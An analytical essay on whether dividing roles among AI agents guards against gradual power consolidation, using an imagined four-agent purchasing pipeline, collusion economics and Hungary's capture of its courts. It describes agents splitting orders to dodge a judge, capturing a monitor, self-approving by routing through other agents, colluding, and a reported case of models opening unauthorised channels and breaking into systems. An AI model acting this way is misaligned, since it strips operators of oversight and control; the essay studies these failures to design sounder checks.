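# Can role separation among AI agents resist gradual consolidation of power?

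## What role separation among AI agents is meant to prevent

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it send messages, run programs or make payments. Companies now often assign several agents to one task, in what is called an agent pipeline. Each agent has its own instructions and permissions, and builders commonly divide the work by role: one agent proposes an action, another approves it, another carries it out, and another monitors the process. Builders often call this role separation a system of checks and balances, a term from constitutional politics, where courts, legislatures and auditors are supposed to keep any one office from taking full control. Some elected governments have nonetheless dismantled those restraints slowly, through steps that each looked acceptable at the time. It is an open question whether agent pipelines can resist this any better.

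### One order through a purchasing pipeline

An imaginary manufacturer buys its spare parts through four agents. When the maintenance team asks for twelve pumps, one of the agents, the planner, reads the request, searches the supplier catalogue and drafts an order at $700 per pump, or $8,400 in all. The planner has no bank credentials, so it cannot pay for the order itself.

For orders above $5,000, the judge compares the draft with the maintenance request, the stock records and the company's purchasing policy, then approves or rejects it. It cannot write orders or change their figures. The executor holds the bank credentials but can pay only the supplier and the amount in the order it receives, and above $5,000 it needs the judge's approval first. The monitor can only read the logs and send the finance manager a list of anything odd every Friday. The manager can cancel any order that the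 supplier has not yet shipped.

The operator, here the finance department, is the person or organisation that configures the pipeline and can change its models, instructions and permissions.

Job titles are a poor guide to what each participant can do. A participant's *authority* is what it can bring about under the system's actual permissions. The planner's job is to draft orders, but the executor pays any well-formed order of $5,000 or less without asking anyone, so the planner can in effect spend up to $5,000 at a time. It could also draft two $4,200 orders for six pumps, and the judge would see neither.

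A *check* is a participant whose refusal stops an action, or whose report reliably leads to its reversal. The judge is a check on large orders because the executor will not pay for them without the judge's approval. The monitor is a check only as long as the finance manager reads the Friday list and cancels orders because of it.

### Four reasonable changes

*Consolidation of power* is a lasting increase in what one participant can do without the consent of others. It can happen in the purchasing pipeline during ordinary maintenance.

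Suppose the judge has approved nearly every order between $5,000 and $10,000 for a year, while machines stood idle during its reviews. The finance department then raises the limit to $10,000, so the pump order now goes straight from planner to executor.

A few months later, one supplier has built up a spotless record, and the department grants it a standing exemption from the judge's review for orders of any size. Since the planner picks the supplier, it now also decides whether the judge sees an order.

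Next, an engineer gives the planner and the judge a shared store of notes, because the judge has been rejecting sound orders for lack of background that the planner had already collected. Rejections fall. But the judge now takes prices, stock levels and urgency from the planner's notes instead of from separate records, so it can still refuse an order but has much less independent information on which to base a refusal. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) identifies the same weakness in a design whose checker follows fixed rules. If an agent falsifies the context it passes along, the checker gives a false verdict even when it works correctly. The paper's remedy is to have other components confirm the decisive facts, or to have the checker collect them itself.

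Shared memory is a problem even when nobody falsifies anything. *MACI* (Chang, 2025), a framework for planning with several agents, keeps the validating agents' memory separate because language models are bad at catching their own mistakes. When Chang had early-2025 models reschedule a family dinner around a late flight, GPT-4o's plan left the oven unattended despite an explicit instruction not to. Claude could spot such violations in other models' plans. These are a couple of worked examples, not a measurement, but they explain what the purchasing company gave up when it merged the notes.

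The last change is to the monitor. Most of the problems it finds are trivial, such as a wrong cost code or a duplicated line, and the planner can fix these in seconds while the finance manager takes a week. So the monitor starts reporting to the planner, which is told to pass on anything serious. Political scientists would call this *capture*, which means gaining control of a checking body while leaving it formally in place.

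All four agents still run under their old names, but the planner can now spend any amount with one supplier and up to $10,000 with any other. It also supplies the facts for whatever the judge still sees and decides what the finance manager hears about. The department approved four changes, but nobody approved this outcome, and much of the danger came from the combination. For example, the exemption would be fairly harmless if an independent monitor listed every order made under it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) borrows a relevant finding from organisational sociology, that formal structures can differ from actual practice.

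### Three ways power could gather

No one can tell from the purchasing pipeline's final settings how it reached them. At least three different sequences of events would lead to the same settings, and they require different defences.

One way power can consolidate is for an agent to widen its own access. A planner trained to fill requests quickly might learn to split orders, favour the exempt supplier, or write notes that get approvals, all without any ambition to gain power. Agents can acquire access that nobody gave them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in a security test in July 2026 opened an unauthorised channel to one another and broke into systems inside and outside the company. OpenAI had meant those agents to work in isolation and had not arranged them as planners and judges, so the incident is weak evidence about whether a judge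 would have stopped them.

In another, the operator or some other insider uses the pipeline against everyone else. A finance director with a stake in the exempt supplier could make all four changes deliberately and give the same innocent reasons for each, without any agent misbehaving. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company deploying the assistant, the user and the airline could each have prevented this. The deploying company, for example, could have required explicit approval. The scenario treats the humans around the agent as safeguards, but an approval requirement offers no protection if the person who controls it wants the ticket.

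In the third, convenience erodes the checks without anyone intending it. This is what happens in the purchasing story above, and it seems the easiest of the three to believe because the pressure towards it is constant and mostly sensible. *Single agent or multiple agents*, Microsoft's guidance for companies adopting agents, notes that financial services often require one agent to prepare transactions and another to validate them. But it also tells readers not to assume that a planner, a reviewer and an executor must be separate agents, since one agent switching between personas is often enough, at lower cost and with less delay. It concedes that a single agent with broad duties needs permissions for all of them, which is what role separation is meant to avoid.

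In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider systems in which one organisation controls every agent and the agents' aims broadly agree. Even in this favourable setting, they expect people to delegate more and more decisions to networks of agents, leaving fewer opportunities for direct oversight. They also list conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently, among the main ways such systems fail. A company could therefore mistake agreement among its agents for evidence that they need less oversight.

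One of the three stories can lead to another. After somebody raises a limit for convenience, a dishonest director can use the higher limit, and so can an agent that has learned to exploit it.

### Two ancestries, and Drexler's proposal

The purchasing pipeline copies an old rule from accounting. *Separation of duties* gives the steps of a sensitive transaction to different people so that nobody can complete it alone. David Clark and David Wilson gave the classic statement of the rule for computer security in a 1987 paper contrasting commercial with military needs. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records, while military systems centred on keeping secrets. In their example, also a purchase, an employee who authorises the order, records the delivery and the invoice, and authorises the payment can pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrive. If a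 different person handles each step, the fraud needs accomplices. Clark and Wilson accepted that collusion defeats the rule, but auditors have kept it. The 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Congress's audit office, GAO, writes for federal agencies, lists segregation of duties among its control activities.

Engineers have carried the rule over to agents fairly directly. *L3M* (2026), a software environment for running agents, splits work between two holders so that neither can complete a harmful action alone. An agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. Some of the splits bind every agent in the system, while others are patterns that a developer may use or ignore.

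Transferring separation of duties from clerks to agents is risky because agents can approve their own requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), which puts a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between a model and the operating system, cites an industry warning that agents, unlike humans, can do this "by routing through each other." If the planner can ask a second agent to submit its order and then influence the verdict through a third, the planner alone has made a decision that the company's records attribute to four agents.

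The other ancestor is the constitutional separation of powers, which James Madison defended in the 1780s. It gives making the law, carrying it out and judging disputes under it to different branches. Some recent designs, including *AgentCity* (2026) and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), copy the three branches outright. Both traditions give different jobs to different people, but separation of duties assumes that a manager assigns the steps to clerks, who cannot reassign them. A constitution has to restrain people who have no manager and who hold legitimate power to change the rules. The purchasing pipeline as first built separates duties well enough to offer real protection against a dishonest clerk or a planner that drifts from its task, but it was not designed to protect against a dishonest finance department.

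In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, brought role division into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of that field had pictured advanced AI as one agent that forms plans internally and acts on them. In an *open agency*, generative models produce many competing plans, and separate critics help people choose among them. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under a schedule and a budget, and independent monitors guide its revision. People can read the plans that pass between these parts. Drexler expects alignment methods to be imperfect, and claims only that dividing the work this way makes their failures less catastrophic.

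Drexler also stressed that the model specifies roles and relationships, not which systems fill them. Very capable AI models could fill any or all of the roles. These systems might then collude, as Clark and Wilson worried employees would. In an online exchange, Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among humans, and that between AI systems "intentional diversity can almost guarantee" that their aims don't line up. This seems right, but someone has to keep paying for the diversity. A company that runs all four purchasing agents on one vendor's model has very little of it. The budgets that limit each agent's task are also settings, and the purchasing company doubled one of them in its first change.

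### The political comparison

Political scientists have terms for how institutions can lose their power while formally remaining in place. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines *democratic backsliding* as the state-led "debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains a democracy. This includes military coups and election fraud, but the kind that resembles the purchasing story is *executive aggrandizement*, in which elected executives "weaken checks on executive power one by one" through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them.

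Executive aggrandizement is slower than a coup and does not replace the executive. Bermeo defines it by its use of legal channels. Each change is either put to some sort of vote or lawfully decreed by a freely elected official, so the executive can present it as the will of the voters. The older method was the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

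The comparison best fits the operator's misuse of a pipeline, since a finance director, like a president, already holds an office with power over the rules. It fits erosion by convenience less well, because Bermeo describes leaders who gain from what they change. It fits an agent widening its own reach least well, at least while agents have no lawful power to amend their own permissions. In all three cases, though, the changes are hard to object to. Each of the four purchasing changes had a reason that would satisfy a fair-minded reviewer who saw only that change.

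### What makes a role a check

One way to test whether an agent is a check is to imagine removing it and ask what another participant could then newly do. Removing the judge from the original pipeline would let the planner place large orders alone. After the four changes, removing the judge would make no difference to orders placed with the exempt supplier.

To pass this test, the judge's refusal must block the executor through permissions, because a model can misread an instruction to wait for approval. The planner must not be able to keep relevant orders from reaching the judge, and the judge must get its facts from another source. The planner must also be unable to change the judge's rules. *AAM/5C* tries to ensure this by requiring an attacker to compromise two distinct human identities to change them. Even then, the judge is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the planner.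 If both models accept a forged invoice, neither objects, and this *false agreement* looks the same in the logs as a sound approval.

A monitor faces a different requirement because it reports an action after it has happened. The report has to reach someone who can reverse the action, usually does so, and does not depend on the participant being reported. Even a perfect monitor is too late to stop a payment that the company cannot recover, though it may still prevent the next one.

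These conditions do not specify whom the check restrains. The judge in the original pipeline meets most of them as a check on the planner but none as a check on the finance department, which can rewrite the judge's instructions in an afternoon. To restrain the department, someone would need a power to refuse that the department cannot take away.

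## When divided power restrains anyone, and why small steps get past it

How to build a check that its target cannot remove is an old problem in constitutional design. James Madison took it up in two newspaper essays in February 1788, while the American states were deciding whether to ratify the proposed federal constitution. In *Federalist 48* he argued that the states had already shown that written limits on each branch's powers, which he called "parchment barriers", were not enough. Virginia's constitution of 1776 declared that the legislature, the executive and the courts should be separate, but it left the executive and the judges dependent on the legislature for their pay and, in some cases, their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that the legislature had then decided cases that belonged to the courts and had habitually directed the executive.

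### A will and a motive of its own

Five days later, in *Federalist 51*, Madison wrote that a branch needs more than a written boundary. Each should have "a will of its own", so the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another. Members of one branch should not depend on another for their pay either, or their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

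Officials need more than independence to resist encroachment. Madison's main protection against "a gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department" was to give them both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist. The president's veto is an example of the means. The motive is an official's ordinary attachment to the importance of the office, which leads senators who value their position to defend the Senate. The arrangement is supposed to work even when no official is especially public-spirited.

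Madison made an exception for judges, whom other officials have to select because the job requires unusual qualifications. He expected permanent tenure to end any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. AI agents are also appointed, all of them by an operator, but the judge agent in the purchasing pipeline has nothing like tenure. It is also unclear whether a language model has anything that works like attachment to an office.

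Madison expected the motive to resist other branches to come from the office. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article by law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that it comes mostly from the political party. A legislator's career depends heavily on how the party does, so a member of the president's party usually loses more by embarrassing the president than by letting the legislature give up some influence. Congress uses its powers against the president when different parties hold the two branches, but the rivalry can almost vanish when one party holds both. Its legal powers are the same in both cases, so a list of them doesn't show whether Congress is currently acting as a check. One remedy the article discusses is to give the opposition party some powers of its own, for example over investigations.

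An agent pipeline is by default closer to one-party government. A single operator writes every agent's instructions, and the planner and the judge pursue the same goals unless someone deliberately gives them different ones.

Bolton and Thrower argue in *Checks in the Balance* that American legislatures need resources as well as formal powers to restrain presidents and governors. For example, a committee entitled to inspect every contract will miss a lot if it has only two employees.

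### Both must agree, and each must want something different

In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, the economists Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) find that it takes a conflict of interest between the executive and the legislature, and a requirement that both agree on policy, to make purely selfish officials restrain each other. In one version of their model, the executive sets the tax rate and the legislature decides how to spend the money. If the executive raises taxes, the legislature controls the extra revenue, but the legislature cannot raise taxes itself when it wants more to spend.

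*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) uses an even simpler version. A president would like to pocket some tax revenue but also cares somewhat about the group of citizens he comes from. He proposes a tax rate, payments to citizens, and an amount for himself and a legislator to pocket. The legislator can change only how the two of them divide the pocketed money, so she would take all of it. The president foresees that he would lose any money he set aside for politicians, so he spends it on his own group instead. As a result, neither politician pockets anything, although both would like to.

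If the two have agreed beforehand to share the money, the legislator leaves the president's portion alone, and the president goes back to setting some aside. If the president does not need the legislator, he takes what he wants.

Dividing authority without requiring agreement can be worse than not dividing it. In *Separation of powers and accountability*, a companion paper, Persson and colleagues warn of a "common pool" problem. If every dollar left in a public fund grows to $1.50 by next year, an official with sole control of the fund gains by waiting. Two officials who can each withdraw money without the other's signature cannot count on it still being there, so both withdraw now. The purchasing company would create this situation if it added a second planner that could also spend up to $5,000 at a time from the same budget. This would be *authority replication*, which means adding an agent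 that can do alone what another could already do alone. It would add no check, though the company might describe it as a further division of labour.

The companion paper also credits separation with a second benefit, which is that two bodies with different interests can reveal some of what officials know and voters do not. But a rival's warnings are hard to trust. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a model by the political scientist Michael Miller in which an opposition leader sees imperfect signs of a power grab and can call the public onto the streets. Because this leader takes office if the incumbent falls, he or she is tempted to raise false alarms. If the public responds too readily, false alarms become so common that an incumbent who expects one anyway has less reason to behave. In this model, power grabs are rarest when both sides have a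 decent chance of winning ordinary elections and the public is not too quick to mobilise. The ambition Madison relied on therefore needs some limits. An agent rewarded for every objection would have a strong motive to object, but its objections would soon be of little use.

### When the checker sides with the checked

A checker may also prefer to get along with whoever it is checking. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) is the standard economic treatment. An owner hires a worker to make parts and an engineer to sample them for faults, but the owner sees only that the parts arrived.

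Honest reports are easy to get as long as the owner can observe every payment in the factory. The owner docks the worker's pay for a bad report but pays the engineer a flat wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying. This fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. If a bad report would cost the worker $100, a clean one is worth up to $100 in favours, and the engineer loses nothing by writing it. Paying the engineer for each fault found does not solve the problem, because the two of them can choose whichever report brings in the most money overall and split it. In this extreme case the reports contain no information however much the owner pays, and the owner might as well not employ an engineer. Tirole is clear that this is a special case. If the owner has another sign of quality, such as customer returns, the engineer's pay can depend on that, and supervision becomes useful again.

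The favours are rarely money, which is too easy to detect. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French public offices and tobacco factories, where foremen tended to take their workers' side and got a quieter workshop in return. The worker is well placed to enforce such a bargain because he knows what the engineer saw and can tell whether the report was lenient, whereas the owner cannot easily tell whether the engineer has been loyal. These bargains need time, since one side does its favour now and waits for the other to reciprocate. Tirole uses this to explain practices that keep relationships short, including job rotation, outside consultants and anonymous reviewers at academic journals. The risk of such bargains also helps explain why organisations run on rigid rules that leave supervisors little discretion. He notes that adding another layer of supervision, such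 as a special police force to check the police, "does not solve everything".

Tirole's engineer falsifies a report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case in which the supervisor accepts a favour and stops monitoring. This collusion may be harder to catch, because the supervisor never has to write anything false.

Dividing a supervisor's role can help prevent collusion. *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a regulated firm that might bribe its regulator to stay silent. When several regulators divide the tasks and monitoring, each has less discretion to sell, and competition between them makes collusion cheaper to prevent, even though the regulators are self-interested. The benefit depends on what kinds of secret deals the regulators can offer, and the paper derives it for offers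 that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances.

In a pipeline of language models, the nearest equivalent to a hidden favour is probably feedback, which can bias a judge without a bribe. If the finance department adjusts the judge's instructions every time a rejected order holds up the planner, the judge's decisions will gradually come to suit the planner. The department could adjust the judge better if it also tracked how many pumps the suppliers took back, for the same reason that customer returns help Tirole's owner.

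### Why nobody resists a small step

Gradual consolidation raises a difficulty beyond whether a check works at a given moment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader plans four changes, each of which would leave the public 3 units worse off. A resistance campaign would stop the leader but leave the public 10 units worse off. Nobody accepts a loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 3, so every change goes through. The public ends up 12 units worse off, though a loss of 10 would have prevented all four changes.

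In this example, the public should act at the start. Resistance would save 12 before the first change, but afterwards it could save only 9, which is less than the public would lose by resisting. At the start, however, the public has seen at most one minor reform, and anyone predicting three more sounds alarmist. A late campaign would again be worth 12 if it could reverse all four changes, but a leader who has gained power in the meantime can usually make resistance harder.

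The same pattern appears in real cases. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) draw on sixteen countries to identify three causes of backsliding: polarisation, the ruler's control of the legislature, and incremental abuses, which "divide and disorient oppositions".

An opposition can divide even when everyone in it loses as a result. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats resistance as a coordination problem. In its model, two groups of citizens can defeat a ruler together but not separately, and a group that protests alone bears the burden of protesting and achieves nothing. The ruler can therefore mistreat one group while leaving the other alone, or even sharing the proceeds with it. The two groups may also sincerely disagree about what counts as mistreatment. A ruler respects limits only when breaking them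 would be against the ruler's own interest, so the ruler has to expect the groups to respond together.

Clear lines help because each group can see a breach and knows that the other sees it too. Weingast applies this argument to England's Glorious Revolution. Whigs and Tories, previously bitter rivals, united against James II and then agreed on a written list of things a future king could not do. The list had force because both parties were now likely to react to the same violations. This account of written limits is more hopeful than the one in *Federalist 48*, but the two are compatible, since Weingast's limits help people recognize when to act and still depend on them to do so.

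A clear line also lets the public treat the first breach as a warning of all four steps. If it does, it compares 12 with 10 and resists, and a leader who expects this does not begin. The leader can respond by staying near the line without plainly crossing it. *The Politician's Province* (Howell and Wolton, 2018) describes another tactic, in which politicians enter a new area without permission, hoping to set a precedent. The leader can also move the line by lawful means, so a line protects people only if others treat moving it as seriously as crossing it. The purchasing company's $5,000 limit was clear, but the finance department changed it to $10,000.

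Rulers sometimes have reasons to accept such limits. In a game-theoretic model by the economist Roger Myerson, a leader needs supporters during a struggle for power but will be tempted to cheat them afterwards. A leader whom nobody can hold to account therefore recruits few supporters. A leader who gathers supporters into a court that could bring the leader down can make believable promises and so attract more people. The court's power depends on what its members expect of one another, much as in Weingast's account. A company that wanted customers to trust its agents might accept an outside check for similar reasons, but only while it needed those customers.

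### Why sensible people approve the next step

The four-step illustration assumes that the public dislikes every change. Often people support the changes, and they need not be foolish to do so.

Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski built a model of step-by-step democratic erosion, which Grillo and colleagues explain in their review. The voters want good policy and value elections only as a way to replace a bad government with a better one. In each period, the incumbent can tilt the rules a little to raise the chance of staying in office after losing the voters' support, and these advantages accumulate. The challenger is sometimes what the voters want and sometimes an extremist whose policies they would like less than the incumbent's. Replacing the incumbent with an extremist means accepting worse policy now to keep a real choice later.

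If the incumbent is popular, voters doubt that they will ever need that choice, so they keep supporting the incumbent as the rules are tilted further. An unpopular incumbent also tilts the rules, because a leader who expects to lose a fair contest has little to gain from behaving well. Voters expect this and withdraw their support even when the challenger is bad, which makes tilting the rules even more attractive. Grillo and colleagues conclude that both very secure and very insecure incumbents are associated with backsliding. Popularity is therefore no sign that a request for more power is safe to grant. The purchasing company made a similar inference when it treated the supplier's spotless record as a reason to exempt it.

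Acemoglu and colleagues explain why voters might want to abolish a check altogether. In their model, a president under checks and balances has no illicit income, so he values the first dollar highly and is cheap to bribe. If the poor majority elects a president who promises to tax the rich and share out the money, a well-organised rich elite can buy him off. A president without checks already takes what he likes, so a bribe tempts him less, and he also redistributes. When voters think the elite is likely to bribe the president, they may reasonably accept some theft by him in return for redistribution. The model predicts fewer checks where inequality is high and the elite is well organised.

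Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with three referendums. In December 1999, 72% of Venezuelan voters approved Hugo Chávez's new constitution, which abolished one of the two legislative chambers and gave the president more power over economic matters. In September 2008, 64% of Ecuadorian voters approved a constitution that let Rafael Correa suspend the legislature and take back monetary policy from the central bank. In January 2009, 61% of Bolivian voters approved wider powers for Evo Morales. In all three countries, Acemoglu and colleagues find considerable evidence that supporters of the changes wanted to break an oligarchy's hold on government. They concede that the presidents did not explicitly argue in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to bribe. The cases are therefore better evidence for the general motive than for the bribery mechanism.

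*Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2023) finds that even a well-meaning court gives way to an executive, though judges, unlike voters, do not have to choose between two candidates. In the paper's model, the executive keeps claiming more authority, and the court can stop this permanently at any time by ruling against a claim. But the court also cares, as it should, about whether the government can deal with disruptions. Refusing a claim would give up flexibility that the country might need, while approving it concedes only one more step. The court faces the same comparison at the next claim, and is always willing to allow more. A 2020 version of the paper concludes that "Separated powers cannot permanently constrain individual ambitions."

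Grillo and colleagues explain why later refusals are less attractive. If the court refuses a new claim, the executive still keeps all the authority it won earlier, so a late refusal protects less than an early one would have.

The result is strong, but it depends on the model's assumptions that a refusal is final and that authority, once granted, is permanent. A court that could approve a power for the length of an emergency and then review it would face a much easier decision.

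### Mistakes that accumulate and mistakes that lapse

A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows roughly how much difference a time limit would make. A judge receives a stream of requests for wider powers, all of which it ought to refuse, and it wrongly approves 10% of them. If grants are permanent, the requester gains an average of one undeserved power for every ten requests, or a hundred after a thousand requests. The total has no limit, and a more accurate judge only makes it grow more slowly.

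Under an *expiry rule*, which lawyers call a sunset clause, a granted power lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. If each grant lapses after ten further requests, the only undeserved powers in force are those won during the last ten requests. At the same 10% error rate, that is one on average. There are none about 35% of the time and three or more about 7% of the time, but the number stays near one however long the process runs, even though the judge is as fallible as before.

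Lax renewal undoes most of this. If the judge approves nine renewals in ten, an undeserved power lasts ten terms on average instead of one, and the number in force climbs towards ten. Chávez received the power to rule by decree for one year in 2000, then again in 2007 and 2010 for eighteen months each time. Renewal is most useful when a different judge decides it, because a judge that wrongly approved a request once may well do so again. A second model that shares the first one's errors would be little better.

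The illustration has so far kept the judge's error rate fixed, which is optimistic. An undeserved power may help its holder weaken the judge, for example by controlling more of the information the judge receives or by changing how judges are appointed, as Hungary's government did after 2010. Suppose again that grants are permanent, and that each undeserved power adds five percentage points to the judge's error rate.

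| Undeserved powers already held | Chance that the judge passes the next request | Average number of requests until the next success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 9 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 18 | 100% | 1 |

The first success still takes ten requests on average. The tenth success now comes after about 40 requests instead of 100, and after about 51 requests the judge approves everything. For most of the first ten or fifteen requests, this judge would look much like the judge with a constant error rate, so a review of its early record would give little warning.

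An expiry rule can still contain the growth if each undeserved power weakens the judge only mildly. An undeserved power raises the error rate by five percentage points for ten requests, so it produces half of another on average. That half produces a quarter, and so on, so the number in force settles at about two instead of one. If each power added ten points, it would produce one full successor before expiring, and the number would keep climbing until the judge refused almost nothing. In that case, halving the term to five requests would bring the number back to about one. The right term length therefore depends on how much damage a power can do while it lasts, which a designer will often have to guess.

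All of this assumes that the damage ends when the power expires, which isn't always true. A judge appointed under a temporary law may stay on the bench for decades after the law lapses, and an agent given a week's access to a checker's instructions can make changes that remain after the access ends. An expiry rule is therefore a poor substitute for refusing to grant power over the checker at all.

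### Conditions to look for

The purchasing pipeline has already shown that a checker needs a refusal that binds, a view of every relevant case, facts of its own and mistakes that differ from the planner's. The arguments from politics and economics add that a check will hold against small steps to the extent that:

- the checker has a reason to refuse that the participant under review does not share;
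- neither that participant nor anyone behind it controls the checker's appointment, pay, instructions or removal;
- the checker has enough time and resources to use its powers;
- someone adds up the steps and compares the total with a line clear enough for others to recognise a breach and respond together;
- new powers lapse unless someone whom their holder has not weakened decides to renew them.

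## How elected governments captured courts and legislatures

In early 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court looked like a strong check. It could annul any statute, anyone could ask it to, and it had done so often since 1990. Government and opposition parties had an equal say in nominating its judges. But a two-thirds majority in parliament could change all of these rules. *Court-Packing Accomplished* (Szente, 2023) records that by 2016 the governing parties had nominated every judge on the Court.

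Elected governments captured courts and legislatures by nearly all lawful means. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* describes how a series of legal moves can turn a constitutional democracy into an autocracy. Scheppele, a Princeton scholar who worked at the Hungarian court in the 1990s, has since called this method *autocratic legalism*.

### A majority that could amend anything

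Hungary's parliament has one chamber, so the Court was the main restraint on a governing majority. Parliament could overrule the Court by amending the constitution. In *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, Scheppele (2013) explains that this power made sense as a safety valve against a very powerful court, and that parliament had used it only once in more than twenty years. The arrangement worked as long as no single party won two-thirds of the seats.

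In April 2010, Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán and running with a small Christian Democratic ally, won 262 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament, more than the 258 needed to amend the constitution. The Socialists had governed through a slump in which annual growth fell from 4% to minus 5%, and several other parties had collapsed. Fidesz and its ally won 53% of the party-list vote, but received 68% of the seats because the election system favoured the largest party.

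Fidesz called the result a "revolution through the ballot box" and a mandate for profound change. Scheppele later told a US congressional commission that the party had never said during the campaign it would change the whole constitutional system.

### The Constitutional Court

On 5 July 2010, parliament amended the constitution to change how constitutional judges were nominated. Until then, a committee with equal places for every parliamentary party had proposed candidates and two-thirds of parliament had elected them, so neither side could fill the Court alone. The amendment gave parties places on the committee in proportion to their seats, which gave Fidesz control of both nomination and election. The government could defend the change by citing its mandate and the many parliamentary committees that work this way. The opposition was too small to block an amendment, and the Court had traditionally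 declined to judge the content of amendments.

The same amendment deleted a clause requiring four-fifths of MPs to agree on the procedure for preparing a new constitution, according to *Request for the opening of a monitoring procedure in respect of Hungary* (Lundgren and Fischerová, 2013), a report to the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human-rights organisation. The clause would have given the opposition a veto over the drafting rules, but two-thirds of MPs could remove it because nothing protected the clause itself.

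Parliament next narrowed the Court's jurisdiction. It had put a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments to public officials, on the theory that such payments were improper income. The Court struck the tax down in late October 2010. On 16 November parliament amended the constitution so that the Court could review tax and budget laws only for breaches of a few rights, such as human dignity and data protection. The constitution adopted the following year kept this limit for as long as state debt exceeded half of GDP, which made the limit look like a fiscal precaution.

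Hungarian campaigners anticipated the amendment. HCLU's *Five NGOs' Joint Letter to the Venice Commission* (2010), dated 4 November, asked the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, which can only advise, for its position. In protest, some opposition parties left the committee preparing the new constitution, but Fidesz did not need their votes. When parliament re-enacted the tax, the Court annulled it again in May 2011, using the human-dignity exception. Szente finds that the Court never used the exceptions under the new constitution.

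Fidesz and its ally adopted that constitution on 18 April 2011, five weeks after tabling the draft. They presented it as finally ending the communist era, because the existing constitution was formally still the 1949 text, heavily amended. The opposition asked for a referendum. Fidesz answered that the election had settled the matter, and sent eight million people a questionnaire. It covered twelve topics, including life imprisonment and votes for parents on behalf of their children, but had no question about what people thought of the draft.

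The new constitution enlarged the Court from 11 judges to 15. Another amendment, in June 2011, brought the change forward, and on 27 June parliament elected five new judges, including a sitting Fidesz MP who had co-sponsored the amendment. A larger bench was defensible, since the Court was about to hear many more individual complaints against court judgments. The Court also lost a source of cases, because people could no longer challenge laws that did not affect them personally. The Venice Commission had itself called the right to bring such challenges unusual in Europe and a possible burden on the Court. Szente concludes that the Court's main role shifted from checking the legislature to checking other courts.

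The Court resisted at first. During 2012 it annulled several measures, including a law punishing homeless people for living in public places and a rule tying student grants to later work in Hungary. Lundgren and Fischerová report that most such decisions passed by ten votes to five, with the newly elected judges very often in the minority. Parliament responded on 11 March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which gave many of the rejected policies a basis in the constitution. It also repealed the Court's rulings from before 2012 and barred it from reviewing the content of future amendments. The head of the Council of Europe had asked parliament to wait, and Germany and the United States had voiced concern, but none of them could vote on the amendment.

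After that, the Court was more useful to the government intact. Vincze (2024), in *Schrödinger's Judiciary*, notes that from 2015 the government asked the Court to interpret the constitution on politically sensitive questions and always got the answer it hoped for. At other times the Court helped by avoiding a ruling. Szente's main example is its failure to rule on a law that set nearly impossible conditions for the Central European University, founded by the financier George Soros.

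### The ordinary courts

A government can handpick fifteen constitutional judges, but Hungary has about 2,500 ordinary ones. Fidesz concentrated on the people who manage them.

Hungarian legislation adopted at the end of 2011 cut the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Fidesz said the older judges' legal training was out of date. The government was meanwhile planning to raise the general retirement age from 62 to 65. Lundgren and Fischerová put the number of judges forced out at about 270 in one passage and over 300 in another. Either figure is more than a tenth of the judiciary. Judges in Hungary rise through the ranks over a career, so the oldest tended to hold the senior posts.

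Two courts could have stopped this, and both eventually ruled against it. The Constitutional Court split seven to seven in July 2012, and its president's vote decided the case in the judges' favour. The EU's Court of Justice followed in November, treating it as age discrimination. By then the government had been able to fill the senior posts. Scheppele reports that the government let the judges return to the bench, but not to their old leadership positions.

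Parliament separately removed András Baka, a critic of the reforms, as president of the Supreme Court. It renamed the court the Kúria and kept every judge except Baka. A new rule required the president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's long service on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. Vincze adds that Baka's successor also followed professional ethics more than political expectations. Parliament then changed the law again so that a candidate who had never served in an ordinary court could become president.

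From January 2012 a new National Judicial Office ran the courts in place of a council of judges. Parliament elected the office's president for nine years by a two-thirds vote. The president could choose court presidents, move judges, and transfer cases between courts. The government defended the transfers as a way to reduce backlogs. Nobody had consulted the Supreme Court or the bar association about the plans for the judiciary. The Venice Commission sharply criticised the plans in March 2012, and the government gave up the power to transfer cases in 2013.

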